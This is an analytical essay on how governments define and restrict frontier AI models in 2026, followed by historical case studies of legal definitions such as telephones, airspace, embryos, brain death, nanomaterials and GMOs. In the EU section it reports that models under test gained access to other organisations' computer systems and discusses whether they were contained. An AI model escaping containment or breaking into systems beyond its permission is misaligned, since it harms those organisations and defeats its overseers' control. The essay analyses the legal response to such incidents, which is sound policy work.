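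Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This first, limited release may come well before the public one.

The compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order let developers work out before training whether a model would be covered. Under the 2026 order, developers can find out only once they have a model that officials can test, and they have to ask the officials for the result.

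The secrecy has some justification, because a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold if the test were public. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers a government benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than the Biden order. But outside researchers can't check whether a classified benchmark measures what officials think it measures, and such checks have found serious faults in public ones. This benchmark also tests only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

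Under section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and the order does not rely on any.

### What the government did before the test was due

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off access to both models to comply, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Anthropic presumably withdrew them from everyone because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

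The public knows only the outline of the government's reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government apparently acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. It calls the decision arbitrary because officials used neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. A working jailbreak for a model that is very good at hacking could justify acting quickly. But few people outside the government and the companies can tell how serious this one was, or whether competing models had the same weakness.

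The legal basis is also doubtful. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that this theory fits a chatbot poorly. A foreign user has access to text that the model has not yet written, and Commerce's export-control bureau has taken the position that such "potential access" is not a release. The department could in principle have classified the models themselves as controlled items. However, the category for model weights (the trained parameters) was supposed to come from a Biden-era rule, which the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

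Anthropic could have sued, but its options were poor. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export-control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review agencies. Anthropic could mainly have brought constitutional claims or argued that the department exceeded its powers. The latter argument seems reasonable, given the doubts about deemed exports. But a full lawsuit would probably have outlasted the ban, because the models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew them.

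OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request and there was apparently no formal order for a court to overturn. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

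Before the OpenAI case, it was possible that the government was singling out Anthropic, with which it already had a poor relationship. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) takes the OpenAI case as a sign of a policy for the whole industry. That is reasonable, although the government treated the two companies differently. Anthropic lost models that customers were already using, while OpenAI accepted a narrower launch.

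Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had used its "voluntary" system to shape the release of two leading models. That is a fair description of the government's influence, but officials had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the framework, so unless they finished very early, neither decision applied the test that the order calls for.

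Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

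Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. The description fits the events of June quite well. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just watched the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models off the market. It is harder to tell whether the description still fits, because the framework remains secret and outsiders can't easily find out how many later models the NSA has found to be covered or what the government asked of their developers.

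### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that models under test had gained access to other organisations' computer systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extend to such incidents.

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could then engage with companies only informally. The office gained the power to compel them on 2 August, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent information requests to more than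 30 AI companies by 26 August.

In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The Commission said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

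The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December, although *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this an investigation. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

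### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

The legal dispute is mainly about the phrase "placing on the market". Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This definition is easy to apply to a chatbot that anyone in Paris can use, but much harder to apply to a model that only the developer's own staff have used.

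Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service (its first use for its intended purpose). Recital 25 explains that the Act should not undermine research and development. The companies therefore have a straightforward defence, which is that the incidents happened during tests. There are at least four replies to this defence.

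The first concerns where the test took place. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that enters another company's computers has certainly reached the real world. But the Act's rules on such testing cover planned trials with human participants and approval from the authorities, and the developers had intended to keep their tests contained. On this reading, a company that carefully plans a real-world trial has legal duties that don't apply to a company that fails to contain its tests. That result is odd, but it may be the correct reading of the Act.

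The second reply is that an internal model may legally be the same model as one already on sale, because the Commission counts every version from one large pre-training run as a single model. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in its incident. If that model came from the same pre-training run as a product sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had placed it on the market long ago. The argument fails if the model came from a new run.

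Using a model inside a company may also count as deployment. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a developer deploys an AI system internally, or once people in the EU, such as a foreign developer's staff there, use the system's output. Recital 97 gives this some support. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Other internal uses may well be covered, which might include an agent that writes the code for a commercial product. The argument is weaker for a model that engineers are only testing.

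Finally, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing those models, as well as from their sale and use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then rely on the duties a company already has for its released models, without showing that the escaped model was on the market. The company could answer that each duty applies to a particular model, and that Article 2(8) exempts the one that escaped.

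The second and fourth replies look strongest, but both depend on facts about the models that the Commission may only now be collecting. Suppose two models escape in the same way, break into organisations and do the same damage. One is an updated version of a chatbot sold in the EU, and the other comes from a new training run and has never left the laboratory. The Act probably covers the first but may not cover the second. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) similarly concludes that OpenAI had to report its incident under the Act but that companies may not have to report future ones.

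The gap matters more because the Act relies on testing before release. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, the Commission's head of technology policy stressed that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. Testing hacking ability properly requires letting a model try to hack something. If the research exemption is as broad as the companies could argue, the Act requires a dangerous test but leaves its safety largely to other laws.

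Companies can challenge the EU's decisions more easily than the American ones. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but must first send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Its judgment could also settle the scope of the exemption for other developers, though probably not for several years.

### How much to leave to officials

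Even under a standard such as "reasonable precautions", companies know what they will be judged on, which they did not under the American decisions of June. Leaving so much to officials had some advantages. Officials can take account of a jailbreak found after release as soon as they hear of it, whereas a compute threshold ignores it and a benchmark can miss it. They can also change their minds quickly. The Commerce Department's restriction lasted less than three weeks, while the EU has still not revised its compute threshold.

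There is also a good argument that companies should not make these decisions alone. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* accepts this argument for models such as Mythos, whose abilities affect national security, but objects that the White House intervened informally over Mythos with no specific authority and no concrete threshold. It quotes Dean Ball, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A government may have good reason to restrict a model and still lack a proper way to do it.

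These decisions harm people who had no part in making them. A hospital that had built software on Fable 5, for instance, would have lost the model on 12 June, and nothing the government had published would have helped it prepare. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes major uncertainty for companies in general. A developer that wants to avoid the same treatment can't aim for a safe score, because it doesn't know what that score is, or whether the decision depended on a score at all.

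Two recent cases show that a government can restrict particular models before it has a finished test, even if it opposes AI regulation. The cases are too few and their records too incomplete to show how often this will happen or whether the restrictions prevented any harm, though the decisions may have been correct. The EU's questions also don't show how the Commission will interpret the research exemption, since it can ask for information without committing itself to an interpretation.

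Anthropic's models may have returned because officials found that their first judgement was wrong, because Anthropic fixed the weakness, or because the two sides compromised. The models' return therefore does not prove that officials with discretion correct their own errors. When a government revises a written threshold, people can compare the two versions. Without a written threshold, a mistake may go unrecorded and the next official may repeat it.

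Governments can reduce this problem and still keep the power to act in an emergency. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if the censor decided promptly, went to court and bore the burden of proof. Courts have not settled how far free speech law protects AI models, but a legislature could impose similar conditions. It could make each restriction expire after 30 days unless extended by a judge, who could hear classified evidence in private. It could also require officials to publish a short account of the weakness they feared and what satisfied them that the model could return. A few such accounts would give developers a rough test to plan by.

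## How law defined earlier technologies before they were understood

People can check a written definition years later. For six earlier technologies, courts, legislators or expert committees defined a term while informed people still disagreed about it, or kept an old definition that the technology had made doubtful. Some were corrected within about ten years of the problem becoming clear, while others stayed in force for decades.

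### The telephone as a telegraph

In 1869 the British Parliament gave the Post Office a monopoly on sending telegrams. The case of *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880) depended on the statutory definition of a telegraph, which included "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals". The telegraphs of 1869 worked by interrupting a current to produce clicks, which an operator read as Morse code. The telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell patented in 1876, carried the speaker's voice as a continuously varying current. If the telephone was a telegraph under the statute, the Edison company needed the Post Office's permission to run its London exchange.

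William Thomson, the physicist who had given temperature its theoretical definition, testified for the company. In *Legal Testimony*, he swore in January 1880 that nobody could correctly call the telephone a telegraph. He had written an "exceedingly general" definition of the telegraph for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but he explained that he had not meant it to include the telephone.

According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the judges found for the Post Office on 20 December 1880. They rejected the argument that an Act could not apply to a process nobody knew of when Parliament passed it. The decision was reasonable on the Act's wording, because a telephone does send communications by electricity. Thomson was right that engineers regarded the telephone and the telegraph as different instruments, but the court had to decide what Parliament's words covered.

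The judges' reading of the words, which later knowledge did not prove wrong, turned out to matter a great deal because telephony became a far larger industry than telegraphy. The Post Office licensed private telephone companies for a tenth of their receipts, and when the licences ran out at the end of 1911 it took over almost the whole network. Other inventors had to ask for licences too, including the owners of a "Writing Telegraph" whose treatment members of Parliament debated in 1888.

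People kept testing how far the ruling went. In 1898 a member of Parliament asked whether any court had treated a telephone as a telegraph for purposes other than the monopoly, and the minister cited only the Edison case, according to Hansard. In *Postmaster-General v. Mayor and Corporation of Liverpool* (1922), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, the Post Office used the Telegraph Act of 1878 to claim for damage that the city's electric light mains had done to an underground telephone line. Parliament let in competitors from 1981 and abolished the monopoly in 1984, more than a century after the ruling.

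The 1869 definition covered "any apparatus", so it applied to a new invention without a new law, as open definitions are meant to. But it also extended an old policy to the telephone. Parliament had decided that the state should run the telegraphs, and the court's reading of one word put telephones under the same monopoly before Parliament had considered whether they belonged there.

### Who owns the air

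Under an old maxim of English and American law, whoever owned a piece of land also owned the space above it, up to the heavens. Bennett Moses (2003) observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that this must have seemed natural when only the landowner had any use for the air. The rule depended on flight being impossible, but this went unnoticed because nobody had given it as a reason for the rule.

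Balloons first raised the question of whether flying over someone's land is trespass. In *Pickering v Rudd* (1815), an English judge refused to treat a board that overhung a neighbour's garden as a trespass, reasoning that a balloonist would otherwise be liable to the occupier of every field he crossed. The question became urgent only with aeroplanes, which the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. In 1926 the US Congress declared a public right to fly through "navigable airspace", meaning the air above the minimum safe heights that regulators set.

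This left the legal status of the air below those heights unsettled. Thomas Causby raised chickens near an airfield in Greensboro, North Carolina, which military aircraft used during the Second World War. Their approach path crossed his land at 83 feet, 67 feet above the house. As many as ten chickens a day died flying into walls in fright, about 150 in all, and he had to give up the business.

In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns all the air above his land, because it would expose every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. But the Court also held that a landowner owns at least as much of the air as he can occupy or use in connection with the land. Flights take some of the owner's property if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land, so the government had to pay Causby.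 The Court declined to say at what height his ownership ended.

The correction took 23 years from the first powered flight to the statute, or 43 to the Supreme Court's decision. It caused fairly little hardship because most landowners lost only a right they had never used, and those who suffered real harm could claim compensation. English courts reached a similar position. Bennett Moses quotes a judge in a 1970s case about aerial photography who called the maxim "a fanciful notion" because under it a satellite would trespass each time it passed over a suburban garden. The boundary that the Supreme Court left open has become more important since people began flying small drones just above other people's roofs.

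### The human embryo

In vitro fertilisation created what Bennett Moses calls "a new thing, the in vitro embryo". The first child conceived this way was born in England in 1978, and in 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its members disagreed about whether research on embryos was acceptable at all. In the committee's 1984 report, the majority recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime after that.

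The committee chose 14 days partly because a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about 15 days, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. But the committee accepted that development is continuous and that no single stage is more important than the others. Other bodies had suggested different limits, including 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. The committee concluded that the law needed a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and Warnock later defended setting it as a number of days, arguing that everyone can count to 14.

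Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". That seemed safe because fertilisation was the only known way to make one. In 1997 scientists in Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned without sperm by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. A human embryo made this way would not fit the literal wording of the definition, because no fertilisation would have taken place.

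The ProLife Alliance, a group opposed to abortion and embryo research, asked the courts to declare that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. It hoped to force Parliament to pass stricter rules. In November 2001 the High Court agreed with its reading, which meant nobody needed a licence to clone a human embryo. Within three weeks, Parliament passed a government bill banning reproductive cloning.

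In *Quintavalle* (2003) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read the definition differently. It held that the words about fertilisation set when the Act's protection of an embryo began and were not meant to exclude embryos made in another way. Lord Bingham explained that an old Act about dogs could never apply to cats, but it could apply to an animal that people came to regard as a dog only after the Act was passed. In 2008 Parliament removed the fertilisation requirement from the definition and let ministers extend the definition by regulation in light of scientific developments.

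A court therefore corrected this definition six years after Dolly, and Parliament did so eleven years after. The 14-day limit has lasted much longer, but for most of that time it barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for more than about nine days. In 2016 two laboratories reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on going past 14 days in 2021. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023. The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, did the same in 2024, but only Parliament can change the British limit.

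Advocates of a 28-day limit argue that researchers could learn about miscarriage and birth defects from the third and fourth weeks of development, which they can otherwise hardly study. They do not claim that the Warnock committee made a factual mistake. The definition of an embryo is also in doubt again, because laboratories can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that closely resemble embryos.

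### Brain death

Until the 1950s, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped too. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed treating patients in an irreversible coma as dead. Doctors were to check that the patient did not respond, move, breathe or show reflexes, confirm this with a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and repeat the tests after 24 hours.

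The committee gave two practical reasons for new criteria for death. Patients who would never recover were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Surgeons in South Africa had performed the first human heart transplant only eight months earlier. The committee did not offer a theory of why these patients were dead rather than dying or beyond help.

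In 1981 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the Act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain" have irreversibly stopped. Doctors must decide according to "accepted medical standards", which the Act leaves the profession to set. Most states adopted this text or something close to it.

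Later evidence showed that the statute and the tests do not match. Many patients who meet the medical criteria still have a working hypothalamus, which controls a hormone that regulates the body's water balance, so not all functions of the entire brain have stopped. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which the body survived for at least a week after the diagnosis, including one in which it survived for more than 14 years. These cases were evidence against the argument, made by supporters of the definition, that a body without a working brain quickly stops functioning as an organism.

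In 2015, Nevada's Supreme Court questioned whether the tests a hospital had used on a student, Aden Hailu, measured everything the statute required. Nevada's legislature responded two years later by writing particular medical guidelines into its law. In 2021, the Uniform Law Commission appointed a committee to revise the national text. Some of the people it consulted wanted the legal wording to match the tests, while others wanted tests for the hypothalamus, a right for families to object, or no brain-based definition at all. The commission halted the work in September 2023 because it could not find enough agreement.

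Of the six cases, the legal definition of death is the clearest example of a definition that stayed in place after people had shown it to be inaccurate. Either way of correcting it would have caused problems. Requiring doctors to test the hypothalamus would have reduced the number of patients they could declare dead, and so the number of organ donors. Changing the wording would have looked like an admission that some earlier declarations had not met the law.

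The statute's reference to accepted medical standards allowed medical societies to improve the tests in 2010 and 2023 without asking 50 legislatures. But it also gave legislators less reason to correct the statute, because practice could continue under the societies' guidelines.

### Nanomaterials

Very small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, partly because they have more surface for their weight. By 2010 manufacturers were using them in sunscreens, paints and food, and the European Parliament wanted rules. In October 2011 the European Commission adopted a recommendation that defined a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in at least one dimension.

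The upper limit of 100 nanometres had little scientific support. The Commission's own scientific committee had reported that no evidence showed this was an appropriate boundary, since the properties of different substances change at different sizes. The committee had also suggested a threshold of 0.15% of particles, on statistical grounds. The Commission set it at 50%, explaining that the lower figure would have covered too many common materials.

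Counting particles instead of weighing them can greatly change which materials qualify as nanomaterials. Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of round particles 50 and 5,000 nanometres across. The large ones are 100 times wider, so each has 100³ = 1,000,000 times the volume. The powder is a nanomaterial under the definition, although the small particles make up only about a millionth of its weight. Classifying it this way may be sensible if the small particles are the dangerous ones, but the definition doesn't establish whether they are.

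Andrew Maynard, a physicist who studied the risks of nanotechnology, had objected in the journal *Nature* that July. He had once favoured a regulatory definition but changed his mind because the evidence did not support a single size limit for materials that differed so much. He recommended listing the properties that could make a material harmful, such as size, shape and surface chemistry, with values that would trigger action and that regulators could revise. His approach was scientifically better, but it would have required much more testing, and in 2011 regulators lacked the data to choose most of the values. The Commission answered that its definition only identified materials for attention and did not classify them as hazardous.

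The 2011 recommendation was due for review by December 2014, but the Commission did not complete the review until June 2022. By then the EU had written the definition into its binding rules on registering chemicals. The revised version covers only solid particles, deals more precisely with fibres and flakes, and removes an option to use a threshold below 50% in special cases. It keeps the 100-nanometre limit and the 50% threshold. Most of the changes made the definition easier to apply, but none addressed Maynard's objection.

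### Genetically modified organisms

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) defined them as organisms whose genes had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or ...". An annex exempted some techniques, including "mutagenesis", or causing mutations. Breeders had been doing this since before the Second World War by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the plants that had useful traits.

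Gene editing made the word "mutagenesis" ambiguous. With CRISPR, a method described in 2012, a breeder can cause a mutation at a chosen place in the DNA instead of at random. The legislators of 2001 had let the Commission adapt several technical annexes to scientific progress, but not the one with the exemptions. The Commission convened a working group on new techniques in 2007 and later promised a legal interpretation, which it never published.

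A French farmers' union and eight campaign groups eventually forced a decision by suing their government over herbicide-tolerant rapeseed. The reasoning in the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2018) had three steps:

- Plants that breeders obtain by mutagenesis are GMOs, because radiation, chemicals and gene editing all alter genes in a way that does not occur naturally.
- The word "mutagenesis" in the annex does not settle which kinds are exempt, and exemptions need a strict reading.
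- The directive's preamble explains that the exemptions are for techniques with a "long safety record", so methods that appeared or mostly developed after 2001 do not qualify.

The court added that the risks of the new techniques might prove similar to those of inserting foreign genes. It did not find that they were similar, but under the precautionary principle the uncertainty was enough to keep the techniques under the directive.

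Many plant scientists were appalled. EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog, quotes Stefan Jansson, a Swedish researcher who had photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the ruling: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." The complaint has some force, since a breeder could still irradiate seeds to cause many random mutations and sell the result without GMO authorisation. But the judges had to interpret a text that regulated techniques, and a technique's safety record is separate from the safety of a particular plant.

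The Council asked the Commission in 2019 to study the problem. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), the Commission concluded in 2021 that the old rules were not fit for plants made by certain new techniques. Authorisation could be disproportionate given the existing evidence on safety. The rules were also hard to enforce. No laboratory can tell an edited plant from a conventional one with identical DNA, so an inspector would have needed to know the plant's history.

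The 2026 regulation divides the new plants into two categories. Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. A plant qualifies if its genetic changes stay within set limits on size and number. Once authorities have verified that it qualifies, most GMO rules no longer apply, although its seeds must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Category 2 contains the rest, which remain under adapted GMO rules.

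The new line is based partly on the science of genetic equivalence and partly on a policy compromise. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides goes into category 2 even if its genetic changes are within the limits. The preamble's reason is that growing such plants badly can produce resistant weeds or increase herbicide use "regardless of the breeding technique". That concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to conventional herbicide-tolerant crops, which these rules do not cover.

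The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the European Commission confirms that the old rules continue until then. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to EU rules on GMOs in three decades. The law does not resolve every legal question raised by gene editing. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route to the market.

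Opponents are trying to reverse the change. In April, six member states voted against it and three abstained (Council of the European Union, 2026). Slovakia, one of the six, has since sued in the Court of Justice, and a German association of organic plant breeders and others have sued in the EU's General Court (GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). According to SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, the country argues that the 2018 ruling made all these plants GMOs, so they must be subject to the same rules as other GMOs.

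That argument is weak because the new regulation also treats the plants as GMOs, and the 2018 judgment interpreted a directive that the legislators were free to change. Slovakia would do better to rely on the precautionary principle, which is in the EU treaties and so binds the legislators. The French court had asked in 2016 whether exempting all mutagenesis would violate that principle, but the Court of Justice did not answer because its reading of the directive made the question unnecessary.

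### How long the corrections took

The embryo has two rows below because the definition and the time limit had different histories.

| Term | Early decision | What became clear later | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | A court included telephones (1880) | Telephony was a separate and much larger industry | Parliament ended the monopoly between 1981 and 1984, after a century |
| Ownership of land | Owners had the air above without limit | Ordinary flights would be trespass | Congress acted in 1926 and the Supreme Court in 1946, 23 and 43 years after powered flight |
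| Embryo | Parliament defined it by fertilisation (1990) | Cloning needs no fertilisation | The House of Lords acted in 2003 and Parliament in 2008, 6 and 11 years after Dolly |
| Limit on embryo research | 14 days (1984 report, 1990 Act) | Embryos can survive almost that long in a laboratory | Dutch and British bodies recommended 28 days in 2023 and 2024 |
| Death | "All functions of the entire brain" (1981) | Some functions often continue | Medical societies revised the tests, but the commission halted its revision of the model statute in 2023 |
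| Nanomaterial | 1 to 100 nanometres, half of particles (2011) | Experts already doubted the size limit | The Commission changed details in 2022 and kept both numbers |
| GMO | Defined by technique, with mutagenesis exempt (2001) | Edited and conventional plants can be identical | Parliament and the Council made an exception in 2026, 8 years after the ruling, applying from 2028 |

Corrections often left the disputed wording unchanged. The 2001 definition of a GMO is still in force, and the new regulation exempts some of the plants that definition covers. American doctors changed their tests while the statute stayed the same. It may likewise be easier to add an exception to a definition of AI, or revise the guidance on it, than to replace the definition. The EU has so far taken this approach with its definition of an AI system.

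### Whether a scheduled review helps

Only the nanomaterial definition came with a review date. The review fixed several practical problems, but it was more than seven years late, which had no legal consequence, and it left the most criticised feature unchanged. This case gives little support to the idea that scheduled reviews are enough, though one case cannot show that they are useless. The EU's compute threshold for AI models has a revision clause without a date and has not been revised, so it gives little support to the idea that undated clauses are enough either.

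The larger corrections mostly began with someone who could take a grievance to court. Causby wanted compensation for his chickens, the ProLife Alliance wanted stricter rules on cloning, and the French groups wanted to stop herbicide-tolerant rapeseed. Bennett Moses points out that a court has to decide a case brought before it, whereas Parliament can choose not to act. But a lawsuit does not always improve a definition. The Edison case applied an old monopoly to a new industry, and the 2018 ruling left gene-edited plants under rules that the Commission later found unsuitable. That ruling did make the problem hard to ignore, and 16 months later the Council requested the study that led to the new law.

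The EU's 2026 regulation requires more reviews. The Commission must report on the regulation three to seven years after the first decision under it, evaluate it two or three years after that report, and propose changes "where appropriate". A full evaluation could come as late as ten years after the first plant is approved.

### Whether interests keep definitions in place

Groups that benefit from a definition seem to slow its correction. The Post Office earned money from the ruling on telephones and later ran the industry. Organ transplantation in the United States depends on a brain-based definition of death, which gives hospitals and patients awaiting transplants a strong reason to avoid reopening it. In the GMO case, ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) welcomes the Slovak lawsuit on behalf of Austria's GMO-free food sector. These companies had built their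 labels and supply chains on a rule that every GMO must be traceable, but category 1 food will not be traceable. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* describes a similar coalition of breeders, farmers, food processors and traders behind the other case.

By contrast, no large group made its living from owning the upper air or from the idea that embryos need fertilisation, and those corrections met less resistance. This explanation fits the six cases better than the presence of a scheduled review does. Its weakness is that interests are easy to find afterwards. Seed companies and plant scientists had a stake in changing the GMO rules, and they won only after several years. A proper test would predict from the interests alone which definitions will last, then check those predictions against what happens.

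Two of these cases fit poorly with the idea, drawn from Crootof and Ard, that lawmakers correct broad definitions sooner than narrow ones. The broad telephone ruling burdened a few companies that could afford eminent witnesses, yet it lasted a century, probably because the state itself benefited. The High Court's reading of "embryo" was too narrow, and Parliament dealt with its most alarming consequence in under three weeks. Public alarm can apparently prompt lawmakers to act without pressure from an organised interest, at least when the danger is as easy to picture as a cloned baby. Software that wrongly rejects a job applicant is much less likely to cause such alarm.

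### Whether it helps to admit that a line is a convention

If anything, the evidence suggests that people revise a legal line less readily when those who drew it admit they could have drawn it elsewhere. The Warnock committee and the European Commission were both fairly open about this, and their numbers have hardly changed. The definitions that claimed to describe a real difference, between natural and unnatural genetic change or between the living and the dead, ran into more trouble once scientists examined the difference.

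This is partly because new facts cannot refute a convention. If a law sets a limit of 14 days because it needs a clear limit somewhere, a discovery about day 13 does not show that the law was mistaken. It can only change how much research the limit prevents, as the experiments of 2016 did. The statutory definition of death, by contrast, makes a claim about the brain, so a working hypothalamus is evidence against it. Yet that definition has not changed either, so being open to refutation is not enough to get a definition corrected.

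Debate about moving a legal line seems to go better when people admit that the line is a convention. People discussing a 28-day limit on embryo research can weigh medical benefits against moral objections without first agreeing on when a human being begins. The compute thresholds in AI law could work the same way, since even their defenders describe compute as a crude stand-in. That kind of discussion would be harder with a statute that claimed to identify the point at which a machine becomes "autonomous".

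### What six chosen cases can show

These cases are not a representative sample, because lawyers remember definitions that caused trouble and few people write the history of one that worked. Bennett Moses gives the electric can opener as an example of an invention that required no change in the law. The cases therefore probably exaggerate how often early definitions go wrong. They may also exaggerate how often people correct bad definitions, since one that nobody challenged would be hard to find. For both reasons, the cases cannot be used to estimate *s*, the chance that revision fails in the act-or-wait model.

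The starting point for measuring a delay is also debatable. The GMO correction took eight years from the court's ruling, 14 from the description of CRISPR and 25 from the directive. In several cases, people still disagree about whether there was an error. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, does not regard the 2026 regulation as a correction, and told reporters he worried about how modified food might affect people's health (Týden's *Fico* (2026)).

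Most of these technologies also changed more slowly than AI does. Embryo researchers needed 32 years to get close to the Warnock committee's limit. Eight years passed between the EU court's ruling on gene editing and the new law. Over eight years, the compute used for the largest AI training runs would grow by a factor of about 65,000 if it continued to quadruple each year, the rate that Heim and Koessler reported. Eight years was reasonably prompt for correcting the rules on gene-edited crops, but it would be far too late for correcting a compute threshold.

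Legislators sometimes move faster. The EU took almost three years to turn a proposal on gene-edited plants into law, but only about eight months to do the same for the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. Legislators had to finish the Omnibus before a fixed date when expensive duties for companies would begin.
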